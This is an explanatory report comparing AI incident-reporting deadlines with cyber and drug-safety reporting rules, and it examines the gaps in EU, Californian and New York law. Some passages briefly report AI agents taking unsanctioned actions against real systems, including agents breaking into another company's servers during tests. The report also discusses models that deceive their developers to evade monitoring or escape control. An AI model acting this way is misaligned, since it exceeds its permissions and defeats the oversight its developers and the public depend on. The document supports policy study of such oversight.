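# Mandatory incident reporting deadlines and their effects on AI oversight

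## What a reporting deadline is and who depends on it

A mandatory incident reporting deadline is a legal rule that requires a company to notify a public authority of a harmful or dangerous event within a fixed time. The notice is called an incident report. Drug makers and operators of computer networks have worked under such rules for years, and since 2024 legislators have written them for artificial intelligence as well. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and accountability among the purposes of the European reporting requirement.

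Legislators impose reporting rules because the company running an AI system usually knows far more about it than anyone else. The company holds the logs of what users typed, what the system answered, what actions it took, and which alarms went off. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers monitor their own systems. Filters screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower programs re-examine whatever the filters flag, and others periodically search the stored logs for failures that the live checks missed. Outsiders see almost none of this, since customers see only their own conversations and journalists rely on what customers are willing to show them.

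Outsiders learn of an AI failure when the harm surfaces or when somebody tells them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products, and a company may run some of its most dangerous models only internally, where outsiders can't test them. Companies also publish little about what happens after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored 14 major developers on their openness in 2024. The average score for "downstream impact", meaning how people use the models and with what effect, was 15%, the lowest of any area.

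*A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) points out that companies may track their AI failures internally but have little motive to tell outsiders without a legal duty or some reward. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), volunteers do most of the existing reporting, through projects such as the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms and near harms. Such a catalogue is useful, but it cannot include a failure that nobody outside the company noticed.

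The company doesn't know about every incident either, and it can report only what it has found out. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the cases. Some harms are spread so thinly that the company learns of them only if the people affected complain.

### The four parts of a reporting rule

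Suppose a nursery school requires any staff member who learns that a child has hit its head to phone the parents within the hour and explain when and how it happened. Staff who fail to call receive a written warning. A reporting statute has the same elements: who must report, what triggers the duty, who receives the report, when it is due, what it must include, and the penalty for failing to report.

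The trigger is the event and the knowledge of it that together create the duty to report. Here it is a blow to the head that a member of staff knows about. If no member of staff knows, the duty does not arise, however serious the injury. Lawyers use "awareness" for the moment at which the law treats a company as knowing of an incident, which determines when the duty begins. The clock is the time allowed between the trigger and the first report, in this case an hour. The required content is the "when and how", and the penalty is the written warning.

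The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which covers the largest AI models, has the same parts. The deadline starts when a developer discovers a "critical safety incident", a short list of grave events that includes loss of control of a model causing death or injury. The developer then has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The penalty is a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek in court. Every frontier developer, meaning any company that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing, has a duty to report, but the penalty applies only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

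Elsewhere the fourth part is often missing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey that includes India and South Korea, found that 19 of 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents state no consequence for failing to report. Some of these omissions are probably due to loose drafting. In India the omission is deliberate. The guidelines for a national AI incident database separate reporting from punishment so that companies will not be afraid to report. The survey also shows how broad a trigger can be. Under South Korea's guidance for the financial sector, a concern that an incident may occur is enough to require a report to the supervisor, whereas California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident.

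### Telling the regulator, the victims and the public

A company can "disclose" an incident in three different ways. After a child is hurt on a faulty climbing frame, for example, a nursery might phone the child's parents, notify the schools inspectorate, or write to every family about the frame. Each disclosure reaches different people and lets them do different things, and a rule that requires one need not require the others.

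SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as confidential. In urgent cases, they must go to whichever authority fits the danger, such as the police. The law does not separately require them to notify the people harmed. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records act, so a newspaper cannot obtain one by requesting it. CalMatters (2025) noted when the law was new that it does not provide full public visibility. Starting in 2027, the public gets a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated incidents.

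The Legislature chose secrecy because a report might contain details that threaten public safety or hamper the response to the incident. That is a fair worry about, say, an unrepaired weakness in a model. But secrecy also withholds reports from citizens, journalists and academics, who Bommasani and colleagues observe are often the first to identify technological harms. They argue that policy should often favour openness to the public for that reason. For incident reports, they recommended as a compromise that the government keep them confidential but be allowed to share anonymised findings with other companies that could benefit.

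A company can therefore meet its deadline to the hour while its customers, and the people its system injured, hear nothing.

### Regulators and auditors

A regulator is a public authority that receives reports and can order changes or impose penalties. In California, Cal OES reads the reports and the Attorney General brings the cases. In the European Union, reports under the AI Act go to the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police unsafe products, in the country where the incident occurred. Some cases go instead to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the text of the AI Act's incident rule, gives the national authority seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures and requires it to inform the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted.

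Regulators have sources of information besides incident reports. SB 53 requires the larger developers to send Cal OES regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and protects employees who work on such risks if they take serious concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

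An auditor is an outside person or organization that checks a company's AI safety but has no power to punish it. Brundage and colleagues define the job as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". That could mean access to a model's inner workings, its training records, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. The access is granted by a contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

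In principle, then, an auditor may see much more than a regulator does, despite having much less right to see it. How much more depends on the depth of the audit. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, which include the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the top level could they rule out serious deception, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Today's auditors therefore depend on hearing about incidents. An audit's conclusion can go out of date within days or weeks, and Brundage and colleagues want a serious incident to trigger a new review. An auditor who never hears of the incident will keep vouching for a system that has since failed.

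In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

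### First and follow-up reports

Organizations can rarely give a full account of an incident by a short deadline. A nursery can tell parents within the hour that their daughter fell off the climbing frame, but it may take a week to find the loose bolt. Reporting rules therefore split the task. The first report is a short notice due by the deadline, and it may be incomplete. A follow-up report corrects or completes it, often by adding the cause.

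Article 73 of the EU's AI Act allows a provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to meet the deadline with an incomplete report and follow it with a complete one. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also inform the authorities before any investigation that would alter the system in a way that could compromise a later inquiry into the causes. California's rule is looser because a developer that learns more after its initial report "may file an amended report" but is not required to.

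There is no agreement on how much a first report should cover. Sidhu and colleagues compare three designs. The European Commission's template initially requires only a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause to the final report. The frameworks from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology are meant to capture causes from the start. The OECD's version, for instance, covers whether the AI system was the direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether people relied on it too much or misused it. The Commission's lighter design is easier to complete in time, but Sidhu and colleagues note that open questions with little guidance produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows.

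### Where the rules come from

The drug-safety tradition grew out of the thalidomide disaster. The German company Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies before the company withdrew it from the German market in late 1961. Individual doctors, among them Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, had linked the drug to the defects through cases they came across themselves. Governments concluded that they needed a permanent system for bringing scattered cases together. The United States required manufacturers to report side effects under a 1962 law, and Britain opened its voluntary Yellow Card scheme for doctors in 1964. The collection and study of such reports is now called pharmacovigilance.

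Breach notification laws were first meant to help victims protect themselves. A Californian law passed in 2002 required companies to tell residents when an intruder had obtained their personal data, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the state has since widened it several times as new threats appeared. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires notice to a data protection authority, and also to the individuals affected when the risk to them is high. Security laws also use reporting to help defend essential services. In the United States, a 2022 act on critical infrastructure put the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in charge of collecting reports of cyber incidents.

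Reporting duties specific to AI are much newer. The EU published its AI Act in July 2024, but amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the systems Article 73 covers, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York has adopted that law's definition of a critical safety incident. Older reporting traditions influenced the Californian law. The legislators' findings cite the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which drew on the reporting of vaccine reactions, aircraft incidents and cyberattacks.

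### What could speed up or slow down the news

A short deadline gives the regulator a chance to warn other customers who may be using the same model before the failure recurs. But a company that must report before it understands an incident may write very little, or get it wrong. And since the clock starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, a short deadline gives it a reason to put off concluding that one has happened. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes setting the deadline by severity, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest, which would at least limit rushed reports to the incidents that need a fast response.

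Personal liability means that a named individual, as well as the company, can be punished or made to pay. An executive who could be fined for a late report has a strong reason to make sure it is sent on time, but may also read the trigger as narrowly as possible and discourage colleagues from putting suspicions in writing. Some systems instead use protected reporting, in which the authority promises confidentiality or freedom from punishment in return for frankness. NASA runs a confidential scheme of this kind for aviation safety. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions, and suggest that reporting may work better when combined with such protections.

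Off-record investigations, whose findings a company keeps out of the files that a regulator or auditor can obtain, are harder to see from outside. A company can run one through its lawyers, for example, so that legal privilege protects the findings. Engineers may speak more freely in such an investigation, which may help the company find the fault sooner and file an accurate follow-up report. But the findings may also stay with the lawyers. California does not require reports to include the cause of an incident, and amended reports are optional, so a developer could file a complete report on time without ever telling the state why its model failed.

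## The deadlines compared: cyber incidents, drug side effects and AI failures

India's computer emergency team requires cyber incidents to be reported within six hours, while a drug maker in the European Union has 90 days to report a mild side effect. The AI deadlines fall between these, ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. The table gives the main rules as of early December 2026, in calendar days unless it says otherwise.

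| Rule | Who reports | To whom | First deadline | Later reports | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 (EU, personal data) | Organisation in charge of the data | National data protection authority | 72 hours | Missing details in stages | Yes, since 2018 |
| NIS2 Directive (EU, essential services) | Operators in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing | National cyber response team or authority | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report a month after that | Yes, through national laws due by October 2024 |
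| Cyber Resilience Act (EU, digital products) | Manufacturers | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix exists (exploited flaw) or a month after the 72-hour notice (incident) | Yes, since September 2026 |
| CIRCIA (US, critical infrastructure) | Operators in 16 sectors | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | When substantial new information emerges | No, final rule pending |
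| SEC rule (US, listed companies) | The company | Investors, in a public filing | Four business days after judging the incident material | Amended filing | Yes, since December 2023 |
| Drug trials (US, EU, ICH guideline) | Sponsor of the trial | Drug regulator | 7 days if fatal or life-threatening; 15 days for other serious, unexpected reactions | ICH and EU: fuller report within 8 more days in the 7-day cases | Yes |
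| Drugs on sale (US) | Manufacturer | Food and Drug Administration | 15 days if serious and unexpected | New facts within 15 days; other cases in quarterly, then yearly, reports | Yes |
| Drugs on sale (EU) | Holder of the drug's licence | EU database, EudraVigilance | 15 days if serious; 90 days if not | New facts, on the same limits | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU, high-risk systems) | Provider | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | Complete report, no fixed date | Formally since August 2026, but see below |
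| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (EU, largest general-purpose models) | Provider | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; under the Code 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Under the Code, every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Duty since August 2025; the Code is voluntary |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developer | Cal OES | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Optional | Yes, since January 2026 |
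| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developer | State authority | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | | From January 2027 |

One event can trigger several of these deadlines. Suppose a listed company that sells cloud services in Europe discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an intruder has copied its customers' records and the weights of its general-purpose AI model (the numbers that make up the trained model). The company must send its national cyber response team an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, it must send the same team a fuller notice and report the stolen records to the data protection authority. If its managers decide on Monday that the incident would matter to investors, it must also file a public disclosure in the United States by Friday. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, it has until Saturday to report to the AI Office, the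 only one of these recipients that specializes in AI. The law sets no date for companies that haven't signed.

### Cyber rules: hours, to contain an attack

Deadlines for reporting cyber incidents are measured in hours mainly because an intruder is often still inside the network when the company notices, and may be using the same technique elsewhere. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes Chris Butera, an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, as saying "One organization's detection is another's protection." CISA compares reports to spot campaigns that would otherwise look like separate incidents, then warns likely targets. These warnings are most useful in the first day or two and need very few facts.

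The NIS2 Directive requires companies to report a cyber incident in stages. Within 24 hours, the company must send an early warning that covers little more than whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The response team should reply within a day where possible and include guidance if the company asks for it. Within 72 hours, the company adds a first assessment of the damage and any technical traces that would help others recognise the attacker. It doesn't have to give the likely cause until the final report, due a month later.

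The Cyber Resilience Act applies the same steps to makers of hardware and software. They must report severe security incidents, as well as product flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Such a flaw exposes every customer with the same product, so the case for speed is even stronger. The final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, however long the fix takes. That makes sense, since a full description of an unfixed flaw could help attackers.

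The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has the somewhat different aim of helping people protect themselves after a breach. If thieves steal customers' bank details, a regulator who hears within 72 hours can press the company to tell those customers while they still have time to change passwords or block a card.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule is meant to inform investors, so a company's four days to report begin only when it judges the incident material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Because attackers can also read the public filing, the US Attorney General can allow a delay if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

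#### CIRCIA is still waiting

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, is the 2022 American law on attacks against essential services. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the move away from voluntary reporting to two attacks. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software and got into several US government departments. The government learned of it because a security company, FireEye, found the intruders in its own network in 2020 and chose to disclose the breach. In 2021 criminals forced Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel line, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The Justice Department recovered roughly half of it a month later by tracing the bitcoin. CIRCIA allows 72 hours for reporting an incident but only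 24 for reporting a ransom payment, probably because the money moves quickly.

None of this binds companies yet. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final version. The final text went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and, Mascellino reports, was still under review on 10 November. Such reviews can take up to 90 days, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026), so this one could last until the end of December. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

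The draft rule would cover any organisation in the 16 critical sectors that is too large to count as a small business, as well as smaller ones that meet criteria for their sector. Information technology is one of the sectors, so a big AI developer would probably have to report, but only cyber incidents, such as a substantial loss of confidential data or a serious disruption to its operations. It would not have to report that its model had given thousands of people dangerous medical advice. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital might have to report the intrusion, and CISA could hear of it that way.

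At public meetings in June 2026, companies told CISA that 72 hours was too short for the detail its draft required. Officials replied that a company with limited information could send the rest later. Fein and colleagues infer that CISA will keep emphasizing speed and may ask for less information. They also describe an exemption for companies that already send another federal agency "substantially similar" information on a similar timetable. In its draft, CISA didn't identify any existing rule that would qualify, so the exemption has little practical use for now.

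#### The GDPR limit is still 72 hours

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach of personal data. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, and has not become law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. They still have to agree on a text with the European Parliament, where the proposal was awaiting a committee decision over the summer, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. On 3 November *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), from the Spanish outlet DiarioSabemos, reported that no obligations had changed.

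The extra day has met little resistance. The EU's data protection bodies support it, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), welcomes the change but expects it to make "very little difference for most companies", because a first report will be very general whether it arrives on the third or fourth day. That seems right, and it fits CISA's answer to its critics. Within this range, how much a first report must contain matters more than exactly when it is due.

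The proposal would also raise the threshold for reporting, a less noticed change that could matter more than the longer deadline. At present an organisation must report a breach unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the plan as a longer deadline combined with a threshold that concentrates on higher-risk breaches. Authorities would wait a day longer for reports and would no longer receive reports of some lower-risk breaches.

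### Drug rules: weeks, to pool scattered cases

A regulator usually can't tell from a single report of liver failure whether a drug caused it, because patients are often already ill and many take several medicines at once. Regulators find out by looking at many cases together, so drug rules give companies time to write each one up.

The shortest deadline for reporting drug side effects applies in clinical trials, where one case might be enough to act on. The sponsor (the company or institution running the trial) is still giving the drug to other volunteers and can stop. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug makers agree common standards, therefore set a seven-day limit in its 1994 guideline on trials. This limit covers fatal or life-threatening reactions that are also unexpected, meaning that the drug's documentation doesn't already describe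 them. A fuller report is due within eight more days. Other serious and unexpected reactions must be reported within 15 days. American and European trial rules use the same seven-day and 15-day limits.

The US and EU systems differ more for drugs already on sale. The United States requires a report within 15 days only when a reaction is both serious and unexpected. The rest go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that. The EU requires reports of all serious suspected reactions within 15 days, expected or not, and of non-serious ones within 90 days.

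The regulators' arithmetic shows why the days matter less here. One long-used measure, the proportional reporting ratio, asks whether a reaction takes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on all other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction, and *b* is the number that link it to anything else. *c* and *d* are the same two counts for all other drugs in the database combined. Suppose a new painkiller has 200 reports, 10 of them of liver failure, which is 5%. The other drugs together have 100,000 reports, 500 of them of liver failure, which is 0.5%. The ratio is 10, which gives the regulator a reason to investigate the painkiller. It doesn't prove that the painkiller harms the liver, since doctors may have prescribed it to sicker people.

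A drug regulator's calculation is only slightly delayed if the tenth report arrives on day 15 instead of day three, but it will be wrong if that report never arrives or names the wrong drug. Drug regulators therefore count a case only if it has an identifiable patient, someone who reported it, a suspected drug and a reaction, whereas a cyber response team can act on much less information.

### AI rules: deadlines graded by severity

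Some AI failures call for the cyber approach. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that the institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. If an agent enters someone's system, the owner has suffered an intrusion, and 15 days is a long time to wait to hear about it. Other failures look more like drug side effects. If a recruitment program marks women down slightly, one rejection can't prove it, because the pattern appears only across thousands of applications.

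Legislators have responded by writing several deadlines into one rule. Article 73 of the AI Act sets a general limit of 15 days, cut to 10 days if someone has died. It allows only two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. Within these limits, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause.

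The same three deadlines were already in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices: 15 days in general, 10 after a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two for a serious threat to public health. This helps to explain why the deadline for reporting a death is five times as long as the one for a power cut. The two-day limit is for events that may hurt many more people within days. A death after the use of a device may have been caused by one faulty unit or by the patient's own illness, so the cause has to be investigated.

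I would be cautious about carrying that reasoning over to AI, though.

A fault in a pacemaker may be confined to one device, but every copy of an AI model has the same weights, and millions of people may be using it. If a chatbot contributed to one death, a similar conversation may already be under way. The duty to report on suspicion reduces this risk, but only if the provider is quick to suspect its own product.

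Article 73 of the AI Act avoids some duplicate reporting. Providers of AI systems that are medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, under the Act. The same applies to providers of certain high-risk systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law.

Article 55 requires providers of the largest general-purpose models, the kind behind the well-known chatbots, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it sets no deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for companies that sign it. It keeps the limits of two, 10 and 15 days and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. Signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved,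 and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out, so it has no agreed deadline in days.

In the United States, California's SB 53 gives developers 24 hours to report an incident if anyone is still in imminent danger and 15 days otherwise, whatever harm has already been done. New York's RAISE Act keeps the 24-hour deadline but replaces the 15 days with 72 hours, a common deadline in cyber law. From January 2027, a developer subject to both laws will have to tell New York about an incident up to 12 days before it must tell California. Companies will probably plan their internal work around the New York deadline, because the facts they gather for one state will include most of what the other requires.

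### Whether Article 73 already applies

High-risk systems are those in sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment adopted by the European Parliament and Council of the EU in July 2026, postponed most of the rules for these systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for the products.

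The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but the reporting duty is in Article 73, which is in a different chapter. Under the literal wording of the amended Article 113, which sets the starting dates, the duty has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, as originally planned. The recital that explains the delay also refers to obligations "laid down in" the three sections, which don't include reporting. There is a sensible argument for this result, since a company can report a death without the technical standard it needs to prove that its hiring software is accurate enough.

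However, Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, in Section 1, sets the test for which systems are high-risk. With Article 6 on hold, it is hard to say that any system is legally high-risk today.

The amended Article 111(2) also strengthens the case. The Act as a whole applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date only if their design changes significantly from that date on. The main exception is the list of banned practices, which applies regardless. Every system now on sale went on the market before that date. The regulation's treatment of machinery provides further support. The Parliament and Council moved machinery out of the Act's ordinary regime and told the Commission to write equivalent duties, including those in Article 73, into the machinery rules by August 2028, to match the start of the high-risk requirements.

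The most plausible reading is that Article 73 is in force but does not yet bind anyone. This is an inference from how the provisions fit together, and a national authority could dispute it after a serious enough accident. The authority would find Article 111(2) harder to argue around than Article 6, because the wording about existing systems leaves little room for another interpretation.

The exemption may also last well beyond 2027. If a provider launches a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it, the provider would never owe an Article 73 report. A recital extends the same treatment to later units of the same type and model. Providers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 in any case. For other systems, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on what counts as a significant change, since companies often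 update AI software.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties, by contrast, began in September 2026, 15 months before its main security requirements, and they cover products that were already on the market. European cybersecurity authorities will therefore have more than a year of reports when they start to enforce the rest of the law, while the authorities for high-risk AI will probably start with none.

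Regulation 2026/1744 also changed who receives some reports. The provider of a high-risk system will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority if the same company or group also makes the general-purpose model the system is built on, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The time limits stay the same. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred.

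### Deadlines in twenty jurisdictions

Few jurisdictions outside the United States and China have a stated deadline for reporting AI incidents. The *Mapping* survey covers 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. It lists 27 reporting provisions, some of which are recommendations rather than duties. Eight jurisdictions have none: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have only those in EU law.

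Six of the 27 provisions state a time limit. Two are Indian guidelines with the six-hour limit, and one is a Brazilian resolution that gives courts 72 hours to report harm from generative AI. The other three are European: Article 73, the new provision on reports to the AI Office, and the Code of Practice. The remaining 21 use words such as "promptly" or "timely", leave the limit to a later decision, or don't mention time. Nobody outside the EU has tied a deadline to a defined level of severity.

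*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* argues that a duty without a time limit can't be enforced, because there is no point at which a company has broken it. The argument holds for the delays that matter most in practice. A company's lawyers will know that nobody can say with confidence whether ten days is an "undue" delay, the term used in Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The argument goes a little too far for longer delays, since a regulator could surely persuade a court that six months is undue, and Article 55 is backed by fines.

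Only three of the provisions that the survey classes as binding and in force apply to companies that build AI, and all three are European. If two of them, Article 73 and its AI Office variant, apply to no one until December 2027, then the third, Article 55, is the only binding reporting duty on developers now in effect in any of the 20 jurisdictions, and it sets no numerical deadline.

Several countries handle AI incident reports through systems they built for other purposes. India uses its cyber incident system, Israel its money-laundering and privacy regimes, and South Korea its system for reporting trouble at financial firms. The advantage is that the regulator already knows the companies and has powers over them, and the companies know where to report. The drawback is that the criteria for what must be reported were written for other kinds of incident. An AI failure that leaks no personal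 data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may meet none of them, however much harm it does.

A country can add AI-related events to the incidents that firms must already report, using its existing reporting channel. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to file a report when they suspect that someone has used generative AI or a deepfake, and India includes AI-assisted exploitation among the events that must be reported within six hours. South Korea's general AI law has no reporting channel for serious incidents, but in the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on a notice for operators of the most powerful systems, which may fill part of the gap.

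Each of the 27 provisions requires a single organisation to report on what it controls, and none requires anyone to combine reports from different companies. Financial regulators do require each firm to group its own incidents to look for common causes. For AI, nobody in the 20 jurisdictions is responsible for noticing when different companies' models fail in the same way. Drug regulators can accept a report on day 15 because someone will combine it with all the others. The 15-day limit in Article 73 gives AI providers the same time, but their reports go to separate national authorities and the AI Office, and no one has a duty to combine them.

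## Which AI failures have to be reported

A deadline applies only to events that meet the law's definition of a reportable incident, so a company can report any other AI failure late or not at all. AI laws mostly define these incidents by the harm done, which leaves out many failures that a regulator would want to know about. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, and a California official concluded that the state's reporting law did not cover the event.

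### Serious incidents in the AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
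- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters because many AI systems only give advice. Suppose a program that ranks emergency calls marks a heart attack as minor, the dispatcher follows the ranking, and the caller dies before the ambulance arrives. The dispatcher made the decision, but the program's mistake led to it, so the provider has to report the death. Without that word, providers could almost always avoid reporting by blaming the person who followed the advice.

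A breach of fundamental rights counts as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt or loses money, so a hiring program that rejects applicants because they are women would qualify. A disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is serious and irreversible. On a literal reading, a citywide power cut lasting one evening isn't a serious incident unless it also harms someone's health or damages property.

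Providers have to report a failure only if the outcome has happened. If the dispatcher had distrusted the ranking and sent an ambulance at once, the caller would have lived and the provider would not have to file a report, even though the program had made the same mistake. An event like this, which could have caused harm but did not, is called a near miss.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have included near misses. Its wording was almost the same as that of the EU's medical device regulation, which covers incidents that led, "might have led or might lead" to death or serious harm. The final Act covers only incidents where the failure "leads to" harm. A manufacturer of infusion pumps must therefore report a dangerous fault that a nurse caught in time, while the provider of the emergency-call program has no such duty.

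### Critical safety incidents in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature wrote a much narrower list for frontier models. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
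4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

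These conditions exclude some alarming events, because only the deception category covers an event that has not yet harmed anyone. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California until somebody was hurt. The developer also would not have to report that a model had escaped its control if the model had not injured or deceived anyone.

The definition also applies only to frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers may report incidents with smaller models, but they don't have to. At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said one of the models in her company's recent security incidents was not a frontier model, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

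New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition as California. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to $1 billion in damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Illinois has also copied California's wording. An event that falls outside the definition in one of these states therefore falls outside it in all three, and New York's shorter deadline doesn't apply to it.

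### Drug and cyber laws require less proof of harm

The US reporting rule for medicines on sale covers any adverse event associated with the use of a drug, "whether or not considered drug related", so a company has to report before anyone knows whether its drug was to blame. Filing a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm. The rule's definition of "serious" also includes some events that doctors kept from getting worse, such as an allergic reaction that needed emergency treatment but no hospital stay.

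An AI law on this model would require a chatbot company to report the case if a family told it that their son had harmed himself after weeks of conversations with its product. The regulator would then work out whether the chatbot had contributed. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, by contrast, the provider is the first to judge whether its system caused the harm, even though it has the most to lose from finding that it did.

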